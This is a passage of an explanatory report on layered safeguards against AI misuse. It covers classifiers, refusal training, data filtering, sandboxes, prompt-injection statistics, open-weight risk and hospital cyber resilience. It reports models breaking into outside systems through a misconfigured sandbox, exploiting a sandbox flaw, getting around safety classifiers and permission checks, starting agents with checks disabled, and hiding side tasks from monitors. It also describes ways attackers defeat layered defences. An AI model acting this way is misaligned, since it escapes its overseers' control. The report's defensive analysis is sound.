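In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow made the classic argument that safety devices can cause accidents. He held that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly connected that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Every added safeguard is one more part that can interact with the others. In 1966, a metal plate added to the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

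Alotaibi and Ahmed observed a milder version of this in AI safeguards. Their less cautious model refused 8 of 100 harmless requests without any safeguards. With all seven in place, it refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused it to refuse. Two of the safeguards change the request or the model's instructions, so the safeguards worked differently together than they had in separate tests.

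The combined safeguards also gave less protection than a defender would have calculated from testing each one separately. With the strongest safeguard removed, attackers beat the other six in 57% of attempts, rather than the predicted 47%. The six together still did better than the best of them alone, which let through 65%. The models were old and small, so the percentages probably do not carry over to current systems, though the interactions between safeguards might.

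Layers can also hide faults. If three independent safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and one silently stops working, the share of attacks that succeed rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Because the other two still stop 99% of attacks, staff may not notice the fault for months. Defenders can reduce this risk by recording which layer stops each attack and testing every layer separately with planted examples.

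Perrow's argument is a good reason to prefer a few simple layers to many that alter one another's inputs. It applies less to layers that hardly interact. For example, a backup on a disconnected disk does not change what an email filter receives, and the backup still works if the filter behaves unexpectedly.

Another objection is that layers encourage complacency. People check less carefully when they expect another person or a machine to catch their mistakes. Ghanem cites research in which both experts and beginners paid less attention when automation was usually right, and an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

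If the layers stayed independent, carelessness would have to raise each one's miss rate from 10% to about 46% before all three together missed as much as one careful layer. The greater danger is that complacency destroys their independence. A reviewer who always accepts the machine's result repeats all of its mistakes and adds no protection. Organisations can counter this by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's result, and by planting known faults to check that reviewers are still looking.

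The most serious difficulty is that a miss rate is an average over a set of attacks, but an attacker chooses which ones to send. In the example with easy and hard requests, three layers miss 7.5% of requests overall, but an attacker who has learned to send only hard ones gets through 75% of the time.

An attacker who can tell which layer blocked an attempt needs far fewer tries. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attempts, an attacker who sees only the final result needs about 1,000 tries on average. One who can work on each layer separately and then combine the three solutions needs about 10 tries per layer, or 30 in total, because the difficulty adds up instead of multiplying. Defenders can make this harder by using bans and by returning the same refusal whichever layer blocked the attempt, although a patient attacker may still identify the layer from small clues such as response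 times.

These replies do not justify using the product rule to forecast security against skilled attackers. There is still a good case for layers that make attacks require more effort or resources, or that limit the damage, such as permissions that an agent cannot change and backups that an intruder cannot reach. These layers work without detecting an attack, so attackers cannot defeat them with cleverer wording.

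### A checklist for two layers

Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may share: training data, model ancestry, developer and training procedure, tools and settings, method of checking, and the standard they check against. The questions below draw on that list and on the evidence above. A bad answer to any of them is a reason not to multiply the layers' miss rates, though the layer may still be useful.

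1. Do both layers rely on the same model, or on models with a common ancestor? If one model does both jobs, count one layer.
2. Did both learn from largely the same data? Different suppliers may still have trained on the same public text and code.
3. Do they work in different ways? A permission system and an AI judge are more likely to fail separately than two AI judges.
4. Do both check against the same written rules? If the rules leave out a dangerous case, both layers will allow it.
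5. Can each layer see the attack in question? A filter that reads only users' messages offers no protection against instructions in a retrieved document.
6. Could one password, supplier, outage or wrong setting disable both?
7. Does one layer influence the other? A reviewer who sees the machine's verdict first is not a fully separate check, and a safeguard that rewrites requests changes what the next one has to judge.
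8. Can an attacker find out which layer blocked an attempt, and so defeat them one at a time?
9. How often do both miss the same attacks in a test? Divide that rate by the product of their separate miss rates. A result near 1 is consistent with independence for that kind of attack, while Yang's two AI judges score nearly 5. The test has to be large, because two independent layers that each miss 10% will both miss only about one attack in 100, and it needs repeating whenever a supplier updates a model.

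## Building safeguards into models and the services that run them

A developer can build safeguards into a model by changing what it learns, or into the service that runs it by controlling who uses the model and its inputs and outputs. A downloaded copy of the model includes only the safeguards built into the model itself.

### Filtering the training data

Before training a model, developers can leave text that teaches dangerous skills out of its data. But training sets hold hundreds of millions of documents in many languages, too many for people to check by hand. Some dangerous text also has legitimate uses. A paper on how a virus spreads, for example, can help a vaccine laboratory as much as someone planning an attack.

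In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well such filtering works. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted a model that did not know facts related to biological weapons. They filtered the training data in two stages. A simple program searched for terms such as "pathogen" and kept every document with fewer than two of them, which made up about 92% of the main training set. A small language model then judged the remaining documents and rejected those that seemed dangerous. This stage used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

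The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For the strictest filter, they skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search had caught, which made up 8.4% of the main training set. Always picking the longest answer on the original multiple-choice test would score 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so they also had to repair the test. On a version that hid the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's.

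The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on biology papers. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much retraining as the alternatives in the study resisted.

That is still a small financial obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, and running it for longer would add little to the cost. O'Brien and colleagues think attackers would have more trouble finding suitable text. The team took its own text from fairly harmless research collections that, together with the matching tests, had cost over $200,000 to produce.

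A filtered model can also use dangerous knowledge that someone else supplies. When the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, it answered correctly. They therefore added circuit-breaking, a kind of further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. This stopped the model from using the passage and made it more resistant to prompts that included worked examples. It added little, if anything, to the model's resistance to retraining, and no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the passage. The damage is limited, since anyone who can find the right passage could read it themselves.

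The team also trained some models on deliberately false biology to lower their scores on the dangerous questions, but this failed and often raised the scores instead.

The study's main limitation for cyberattacks and disinformation is that it covered a different subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking skill is probably hard to filter out for a similar reason. Anthropic did not optimise Claude Sonnet 5, a June 2026 model, for cyber tasks, and thinks any skill it has at them probably comes from its general capabilities. Removing all the data that teaches a model to find errors in code would ruin it as a programming tool.

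### Training a model to refuse

After the main training, developers have people rate the model's answers, then train it further to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely, including refusals of harmful requests. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that get past the refusals, and developers train the model on those failures.

Refusals stop most casual misuse without needing a second system to check each request, but the model sometimes refuses harmless requests too. The training that teaches a model to refuse can also encourage flattery, because it relies on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that please them.

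Refusals fail mainly in situations unlike the training examples. Bengio and colleagues report that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages rare in their training data, and that volunteers in one project submitted over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Users can also split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. According to Anthropic, the intruders in the 2025 espionage campaign did this and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm.

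A model cannot check such a claim, and newer models are not always more sceptical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, finds the new model somewhat more willing to accept unverifiable claims of authorisation than Claude Opus 5, released that July. The new model also responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation, improved its behaviour in Anthropic's own app. Companies that use a model through the programming interface have to write their own instructions, so the same model may be less cautious in their products.

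### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks what users send and what the main model answers. Developers can improve it without retraining the main model, and an attacker has to get past both.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with such filters. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*, they flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation (training another model to copy Fable 5). The service then either refuses the request or passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and would sometimes affect harmless requests.

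Filters can keep dangerous abilities out of general use while the underlying model improves. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than its predecessor at most cyber tasks when both ran without safeguards, but about equal when both ran with safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it had found no evidence of a critical way around the model's cyber safeguards. That is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks testers had tried by then.

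Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, which makes it unusually easy to measure how much safeguards hinder honest users. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that cyber safeguards lowered Fable's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks. Passing requests to a weaker model can also create a vulnerability. In paddo's reading of the system card, every successful attack in one set of Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model.

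### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate filter flags mostly legitimate requests when misuse is rare. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 990 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones.

| | Total | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
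| Malicious requests | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | 99,999,000 | 99,999 | 99,899,001 |

Of the 100,989 flags, 990 are correct, about one in a hundred. If staff spent five minutes on each flag, they would need more than 8,400 hours to find those 990 requests. Catching the remaining ten malicious requests would hardly change the proportion, while cutting false alarms by 90% would make about one flag in eleven correct. A developer therefore gains more here from reducing false alarms than from catching more attacks.

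False flags from a cyberattack filter fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as those who test a bank's defences. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of 100 million harmless requests. If security staff send 200,000 of those requests and receive half of the false flags, the filter blocks one in four of their requests, but only about one in 2,000 of everybody else's. The overall error rate does not show this difference.

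Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, which is known as the dual-use problem. A strict filter may hurt defenders more than attackers, because an attacker who is refused can switch to an open-weight model, while rules may limit which software a hospital's security team can use.

### Monitoring accounts

Developers can also review an account's requests together. A request to list a company's staff, another to explain a login system and a third to write an email may each be harmless, but the sequence suggests an intrusion. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign from suspicious activity, after the model had already been used in the attack.

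Repeated flags are much stronger evidence than a single one. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only malicious requests. With the filter above, one flagged request means about a 1% chance that the account is malicious. If a second request also triggers the filter, and the two flags are independent, the chance rises to about 91%.

But for many honest users, the flags are not independent. A security researcher may trigger the same filter every morning for the same innocent reason, so a rule that bans accounts after two flags would remove many of the people who find and report flaws. Bengio and colleagues warn that enforcement can hinder useful safety research in this way. Monitoring also requires a company to keep and examine customers' conversations, which some customers will not accept. Attackers can also spread their work over several accounts and providers,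 so no single company sees the whole sequence.

### Restricted access for vetted users

Developers can address the dual-use problem by vetting users instead of inferring their purpose from each request. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, to approved individuals and organisations. In June, in collaboration with the US government, it gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it had expanded its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

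In the invented example, having a separate service handle the 200,000 requests from security staff would remove half of the false flags. About one flag in fifty would then be correct, up from one in a hundred, and the company could keep a strict filter for the public without stopping the security staff's work.

Vetting can exclude legitimate defenders. A large bank can easily prove what it does, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them. The developer also gains the power to decide who counts as a defender. Approved accounts are more attractive to attackers than ordinary ones, because a breach at one trusted organisation could give them access to the less restricted model.

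Developers can reduce these problems by limiting what a model can be used for, as well as who can use it. Claude Security, a product for business customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to search a customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs, which people then review. Customers get much of the defensive benefit without direct access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for dangerous knowledge. A developer would filter dangerous material out of a closed model's training data and let only trusted users connect the model to a database containing that material.

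### Limiting what agents can do

AI agents need further layers of defence because they take actions as well as answer questions, and because attackers can hijack them with hidden instructions (prompt injection). *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose an organisation's data even if the recipient did nothing. *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* (PYMNTS) includes a security firm's account of another case, in which a large financial company's customer-service agent leaked account data for weeks.

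Training also helps defend against injected instructions. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic exposed Claude to such instructions on simulated web pages during training, and combined this with classifiers. But Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, says the best current practice is to assume that an agent will misbehave and limit the damage it can do.

The main safeguard for AI agents is a sandbox, a closed environment in which an agent can work without reaching other systems. Qi and colleagues also recommend giving agents only the permissions they need, checking each action before it happens, and keeping logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. An agent that can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company cannot leak them, even if it follows a hidden instruction to do so. This restriction also makes the agent less useful, since it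 cannot answer customers' emails.

Developers can have a person approve an AI agent's riskier actions. This works well for rare and irreversible steps, such as deleting a database, but badly when the agent needs approval hundreds of times a day, because people are too slow and soon approve everything without reading it.

Sandboxes fail when people set them up wrongly or when their software has flaws. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In a separate, less serious case, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it.

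Agents may also work around their restrictions to finish a task. Monitoring within Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it starting further agents with those checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses. At ten million responses a day, a rate just below 0.01% would still mean almost 1,000 cases daily.

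Some monitors read a model's written reasoning, which can reveal a harmful plan before the model acts. However, training a model to keep this reasoning harmless can teach it to hide its intentions, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. The company regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

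### How often attacks on agents succeed

Bengio and colleagues collected the prompt-injection results that developers had reported for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over the period but remained fairly high.

Most of the more recent figures come from Anthropic's system cards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the rest.

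| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Very strong attacks, from the security firm Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
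| Opus 4.8, 2026 | General test by Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | General test by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

These tests differ too much to show a single trend. Attacks on Opus 4.6 that never worked in a restricted coding environment often worked when the agent could operate a graphical interface, so the setting can matter more than the model. The safeguards around that model prevented only about a quarter of the breaches that would have occurred without them within 200 attempts.

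Repeated attempts helped attackers, but less than they would have if each attempt were independent. With an independent 4.7% chance of success per attempt, about 38% of attacks on Opus 4.5 would succeed within ten attempts and over 99% within 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%, so some attacks kept failing even after 100 attempts.

Gray Swan's general test compares Opus 5 directly with Opus 4.8 and shows a real improvement. Progress was not steady, however, because Anthropic had found Opus 4.8 somewhat less resistant to prompt injection than Opus 4.7. A score of zero also does not mean that browser agents are safe. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the result would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, and real attackers will look for methods that the testers did not think of. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection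 might never be fully solved.

These figures measure how well an agent protects its user from a third party. They are weak evidence of how often criminals get a model to help them, which depends on refusals, filters and account checks.

### Why the safeguards suit cyberattacks better than disinformation

A user's purpose is hard to detect in both disinformation and cyberattacks. The same bug report can help someone repair a flaw or exploit it, and the same argument for lower taxes can appear in an honest leaflet or a covert foreign campaign. But a cyberattack later involves steps that are easier to recognise, such as taking over a computer or locking its files. Anthropic therefore lets all Fable 5.1 users look for flaws in source code, while its classifiers block riskier cyber requests.

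In an influence operation, the deception often happens after the model has written a persuasive text, when someone posts it under a false name. A filter strict enough to prevent this would also block charities, advertisers, political parties and students practising for a debate. Filtering the training data would not work either, because people learn and practise persuasion in almost every kind of writing.

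Vetted access is also less suited to preventing disinformation than cyberattacks. A company can check that an applicant protects a hospital's network, but if it decided who may use its models to write persuasive political messages, it would in effect be licensing political speech.

Account monitoring is more promising because it can detect a campaign by how it operates, whatever opinions it promotes. For example, it can flag one customer writing as 500 supposed voters, or an agent running a network of fake profiles. However, it covers only activity on the developer's own service, and propagandists can tune small models for persuasion and run them elsewhere.

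Developers are also less sure how to measure the danger. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models, and because its targets were simulated people.

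### What remains after a model is downloaded

Open-weight models are the largest gap in these defences, since most of the layers depend on a company that runs the model.

| Safeguard | After someone downloads the model |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Remains, though retraining or outside documents can supply what is missing |
| Training to refuse | Remains until someone retrains the model, which is cheap |
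| Filters on requests and answers | Work only if the user chooses to run them |
| Account monitoring and bans | Disappear |
| Vetted access | Disappears |
| Sandboxes and human approval | Depend on the person who runs the agent |

Sandboxes still protect honest users of an open-weight agent from hijacking, but they do not protect anyone from malicious users. Theft of a model's weights has a similar effect to open release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025, but they report that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

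The best open-weight models are not far behind the closed ones. The leading open models are Chinese, and Rescorla, much like Amodei, estimates that Chinese models are six months to a year behind, but notes that some recent ones were competitive on certain tasks. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). A model of that size needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, so most people would have to rent hardware to run it. The company renting out the hardware could in principle notice misuse.

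Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

A gap of 20 points may give less protection than it seems to. If Ergo's failures were independent, at least one of two attempts at a task would succeed about 88% of the time, and the two together would cost a fifth as much as one attempt with the stronger model. But a model often fails repeatedly on the same task, and a second attempt helps only if the user can tell that the first has failed. Attackers often can, because they can see whether an exploit has opened the system.

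Safeguards on a closed model delay the spread of a dangerous ability more than they prevent it. If open models catch up in six to twelve months, defenders have about that long to fix the flaws the ability would expose. Mozilla showed the value of such a delay when it used restricted models to repair Firefox. Rescorla concludes that nobody can practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users, and that policy should concentrate on limiting its effects. This underestimates what defenders can do with a delay, but it is right about skilled attackers in the long run.

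Developers of open-weight models can still reduce the risk. They can filter the training data and attack their own model before release to learn how harmful others could make it. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way in 2025 and reported that even versions retrained for harmful purposes did not reach its threshold for high capability. Developers can also release a model to a few groups first. Hosting platforms can remove versions modified for harm, which stops casual users but not those who already have a copy.

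### The marginal risk argument

Supporters of open release argue that a model should count as dangerous only if it adds to what people can do with existing models and other tools. Bengio and colleagues call this addition the marginal risk. If criminals already have an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody, while researchers and poorer countries lose a tool they could study, adapt and run themselves. Defenders also lose a way to examine confidential code without sending it to another company or being blocked by its filters.

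The argument holds only if it compares an open release with what attackers can actually use. A closed model of equal ability does not make an open release harmless if filters and account checks keep attackers from using that ability. Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model, so a mistaken estimate of its risk is much harder to correct.

The more serious objection is that small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose each new open model raises the risk of a large attack by 5% over the previous one. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release changes little, yet after 14 releases the risk has almost doubled. Comparing each model with those available on a fixed date would reveal the total increase. Governments and developers would still have to set a limit on total risk before a release exceeds it.

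## Preparing computer networks for AI-enabled attacks

A hospital can limit how far an intruder gets and how long the damage lasts, even though it can't control which AI models attackers use and some will use models without safeguards. Most of the measures it can take are older than modern AI. Bengio and colleagues sort examples of them by the four functions of resilience (resisting, absorbing, recovering and adapting), but find little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI-enabled harm. The best figures come from ordinary cybersecurity and mostly concern attacks in which AI played little or no part.

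### The four functions in a hospital

Experts who met in Washington in July 2025 broadly agreed that attackers still relied on phishing, stolen passwords and known software flaws, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, helps protect against the first two. Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft estimated in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) that it cut the risk of account takeover by 99.2%, and by 98.6% when the password had already leaked.

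The kind of second proof matters too. In 2019 Google reported that codes sent by text message had stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones, while no user who relied solely on a physical security key had fallen for targeted phishing. AI lets attackers target thousands of people as carefully as they once targeted a few, so the 76% figure is probably the better guide to how well text codes will work in future. A security key produces an answer that is valid only for the genuine web address, so a perfect copy of the hospital's login page collects nothing useful, however convincing the email that led there. An attacker may still phone the help desk in a cloned voice and ask for a replacement key, or exploit a flaw in the login software, like the one Google found in May 2026 that let an intruder skip the second check.

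The hospital can limit the damage from an attack by dividing its network into segments and blocking all traffic between them that no rule allows. A scanner has to send images to the archive, but it does not need to contact the payroll system. If 2,000 devices share one open network, an intruder on any of them can try to reach the other 1,999. With 20 segments of 100 devices, the intruder can directly reach 99, plus any others the rules allow. A more capable AI would still face these blocks, though it could search for flaws in the firewall or follow the permitted routes. Good figures on how much damage segmentation prevents are scarce.

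Staff also have to treat patients while the computers are down, so they need a recent copy of the medication records, on paper or on a separate machine, and some practice working from it.

Recovery depends on backups that the intruder could not reach. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of those attempts succeeded. Median recovery costs were $3 million for victims whose backups were compromised and $375,000 for the others. Some of that gap probably reflects better overall security in the second group. Regardless of the survey, an offline copy is worth keeping because software cannot alter a disconnected disk.

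Restoring a large network is slow even under favourable conditions. Criminals entered the systems of Ireland's public health service on 18 March 2021 and launched ransomware on 14 May. They provided the decryption key for free within a week, but the service needed until September to restore nearly all its applications. Because the intruders had been inside for eight weeks, recent backups might have contained their tools, which is a reason to keep older backups and check them before use. Those weeks also gave defenders a chance to notice the intrusion. An AI agent that completed the attack in hours would remove most of that chance, making defences that do not depend on detection more valuable.

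Backups do nothing about stolen patient records. Only the earlier layers help there, along with deleting data that the hospital no longer needs.

Adapting means changing the defences after an incident, at other organisations as well as the one attacked. EU law requires many hospitals to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident and a fuller notification within 72. If an automated system is using one exploit against many hospitals, the rest can learn from the first report which flaw to close. Such a system could attack many hospitals within a day, so the reports will come too late for some victims. Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks incident reporting prevents.

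### How quickly patches have to reach machines

Patching removes known flaws that attackers rely on, but it protects only the machines patched before an attack. Suppose a hospital patches half of its remaining unpatched machines every 30 days. The share still exposed after *t* days is 2^(−t/h), where *h* is the half-life, here 30 days. The invented figures below compare half-lives of 30 days and three days.

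| Exploit appears | Still exposed, 30-day half-life | Still exposed, 3-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fix exists | 100% | 100% |
| Day 1 | 98% | 79% |
| Day 5 | 89% | 31% |
| Day 30 | 50% | 0.1% |

The exposed share depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*. If AI cuts the time to an exploit from 30 days to five, the hospital has to patch six times as fast to keep the exposed share at 50%.

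Counting only the machines exposed on day 5 understates the benefit of fast patching, because slow patching also leaves those machines exposed for longer. With a half-life of 30 days, a machine still exposed on day 5 stays exposed for another 43 days on average (30 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). Of 2,000 machines, 1,782 would still be exposed on day 5, and their exposure from then on would total about 77,000 machine-days. With a half-life of three days, the total would be about 2,700 machine-days, roughly one twenty-eighth as much.

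Real organisations have been slower than the slow hospital in the example. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on the US government's list of flaws under attack. Mass scanning for such flaws began after a median of five days. With a half-life of 55 days, 94% of machines are still exposed on day 5.

On 21 October 2026, the developers of the web language PHP fixed two flaws in it. Six days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and outside researchers had confirmed successful attacks using the flaws, according to *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026). By then, the slower hospital would have had 87% of its affected machines exposed and the faster one 25%. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies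 and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day the fixes came out. Taking a site offline protects it completely until the patch is in place. A hospital could do this with its page of job advertisements, but hardly with its patient records.

If 31% of 2,000 machines remain unpatched, that leaves about 630, and an attacker may need only one. The order of patching therefore matters as well as the speed. If 40 of the machines face the internet and staff patch them all within two days, an outsider who arrives on day 5 cannot use the flaw to get in. The hundreds of unpatched machines inside the network are then a danger only if someone enters another way, and segmentation limits how many of them an intruder can reach.

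### Using AI to find and repair flaws

No patching speed helps with the first row of the table, where attackers know of a flaw before a fix exists. The remedy is to find the flaw first, and AI is good at this. The largest public test was the AI Cyber Challenge, whose final in August 2025 set seven teams' systems to work on real open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. Bengio and colleagues credit one system with finding 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted. That figure in fact belongs to all seven teams together, and the organisers later corrected it. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives these combined results:

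| Result | Final |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 18 |
| Patches for the unplanted flaws | 11 |
| Average time to submit a patch | 45 minutes |
| Average cost per task | About $152 |

The last figure is the cost per task, not the price of repairing a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a proof that a flaw exists or a correct judgement on somebody else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched, not counting the cost of building the systems. That is 55 times the advertised figure, though it may still be cheap for repairing a serious flaw in widely used software.

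Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the systems' code and records from the contest and found that reliability mattered as much as ingenuity. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through, and the winner gained most of its lead after that. Fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on varied inputs until it crashes, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. The teams' systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, mostly because language models could read the code and work out what input would reach the flaw.

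Repairs were less dependable. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 flaws to two simple patching agents, which produced 110 patches that passed every automatic test. Human reviewers found that 46 of these were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. Others changed what the program did or added a new bug. Among the contest systems, the share of correct patches ranged from 23% to 100%. The two simple agents used a model from February 2025, and current models would probably do much better. But because the automatic tests missed so many errors, a hospital that relies on such tests alone to check AI-written repairs may install faulty ones.

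By March 2026, the teams had used the contest systems to find 83 flaws in real software outside the contest, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google built to search for unknown flaws, found a serious memory error in a widely used database engine. In 2025, it also reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit a flaw that attackers already knew about, according to Bengio and colleagues.

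Defenders can also remove a whole class of flaws at once. Programs written in C, an older language, can read or write memory that they shouldn't touch, and many serious attacks depend on this. Rust, a newer language, rejects most such errors before the program can run. DARPA's TRACTOR project aims to translate C into Rust automatically, and Bengio and colleagues see potential for AI in this work. If the translation is sound, even skilled attackers will have few memory errors left to find. Google has taken a slower approach with Android, writing new code in safer languages, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Safer languages do not prevent logic errors, such as the exception that disabled the second login check.

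In 2026, AI developers began giving defenders strong models before the public could use them. Anthropic did so from April under the name Project Glasswing, and Mozilla's Firefox repairs date from that period. Similarly, an outside review by AI companies drew serious attention to the PHP flaws in August, two months before they were fixed. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

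One of those flaws shows the limits of better searching, because Greig reports that a security audit had already found it in 2024. PHP's small security team decides by consensus and could not agree on a repair. Members feared that each option would break existing websites or create new weaknesses, and nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The AI review seems to have helped mainly by making the danger clear enough to force a decision.

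### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage that a technology gives to attackers and defenders. One participant at the 2025 meeting in Washington expected AI to let defenders close flaws at a speed and scale that attackers could not match. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter of August 2026, is also hopeful about the long run, provided that defenders act during a "limited window". Rescorla wrote in July 2026 that the situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. Bengio and colleagues leave open which side AI will favour, and think the answer depends partly on choices about research funding, standards and access to models.

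Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can read their own source code, which attackers often cannot, and one repair protects every user who installs it. Mozilla's burst of Firefox repairs is the best evidence that AI can help defenders use these advantages.

Attackers need only one flaw and can tolerate tools that often fail, but a hospital cannot let an unreliable agent change its intensive-care monitor settings. Bengio and colleagues point out that defenders in critical sectors lack standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, a constraint attackers do not face. Each repair also reveals where the flaw was, which is how exploit_agent found its targets. More repairs therefore lead to more exploits against everybody who is slow to update.

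Much of the disagreement is about timing. Attackers could spend several years exploiting software flaws faster than users can patch them, and software could still end up with fewer flaws afterwards. The Washington meeting also took place before the espionage campaign of late 2025 and the autonomous attacks of 2026, so its participants' view that attackers' use of AI was only incremental is out of date. Their expectation about defenders has proved more accurate, at least where a well-staffed organisation maintains the software.

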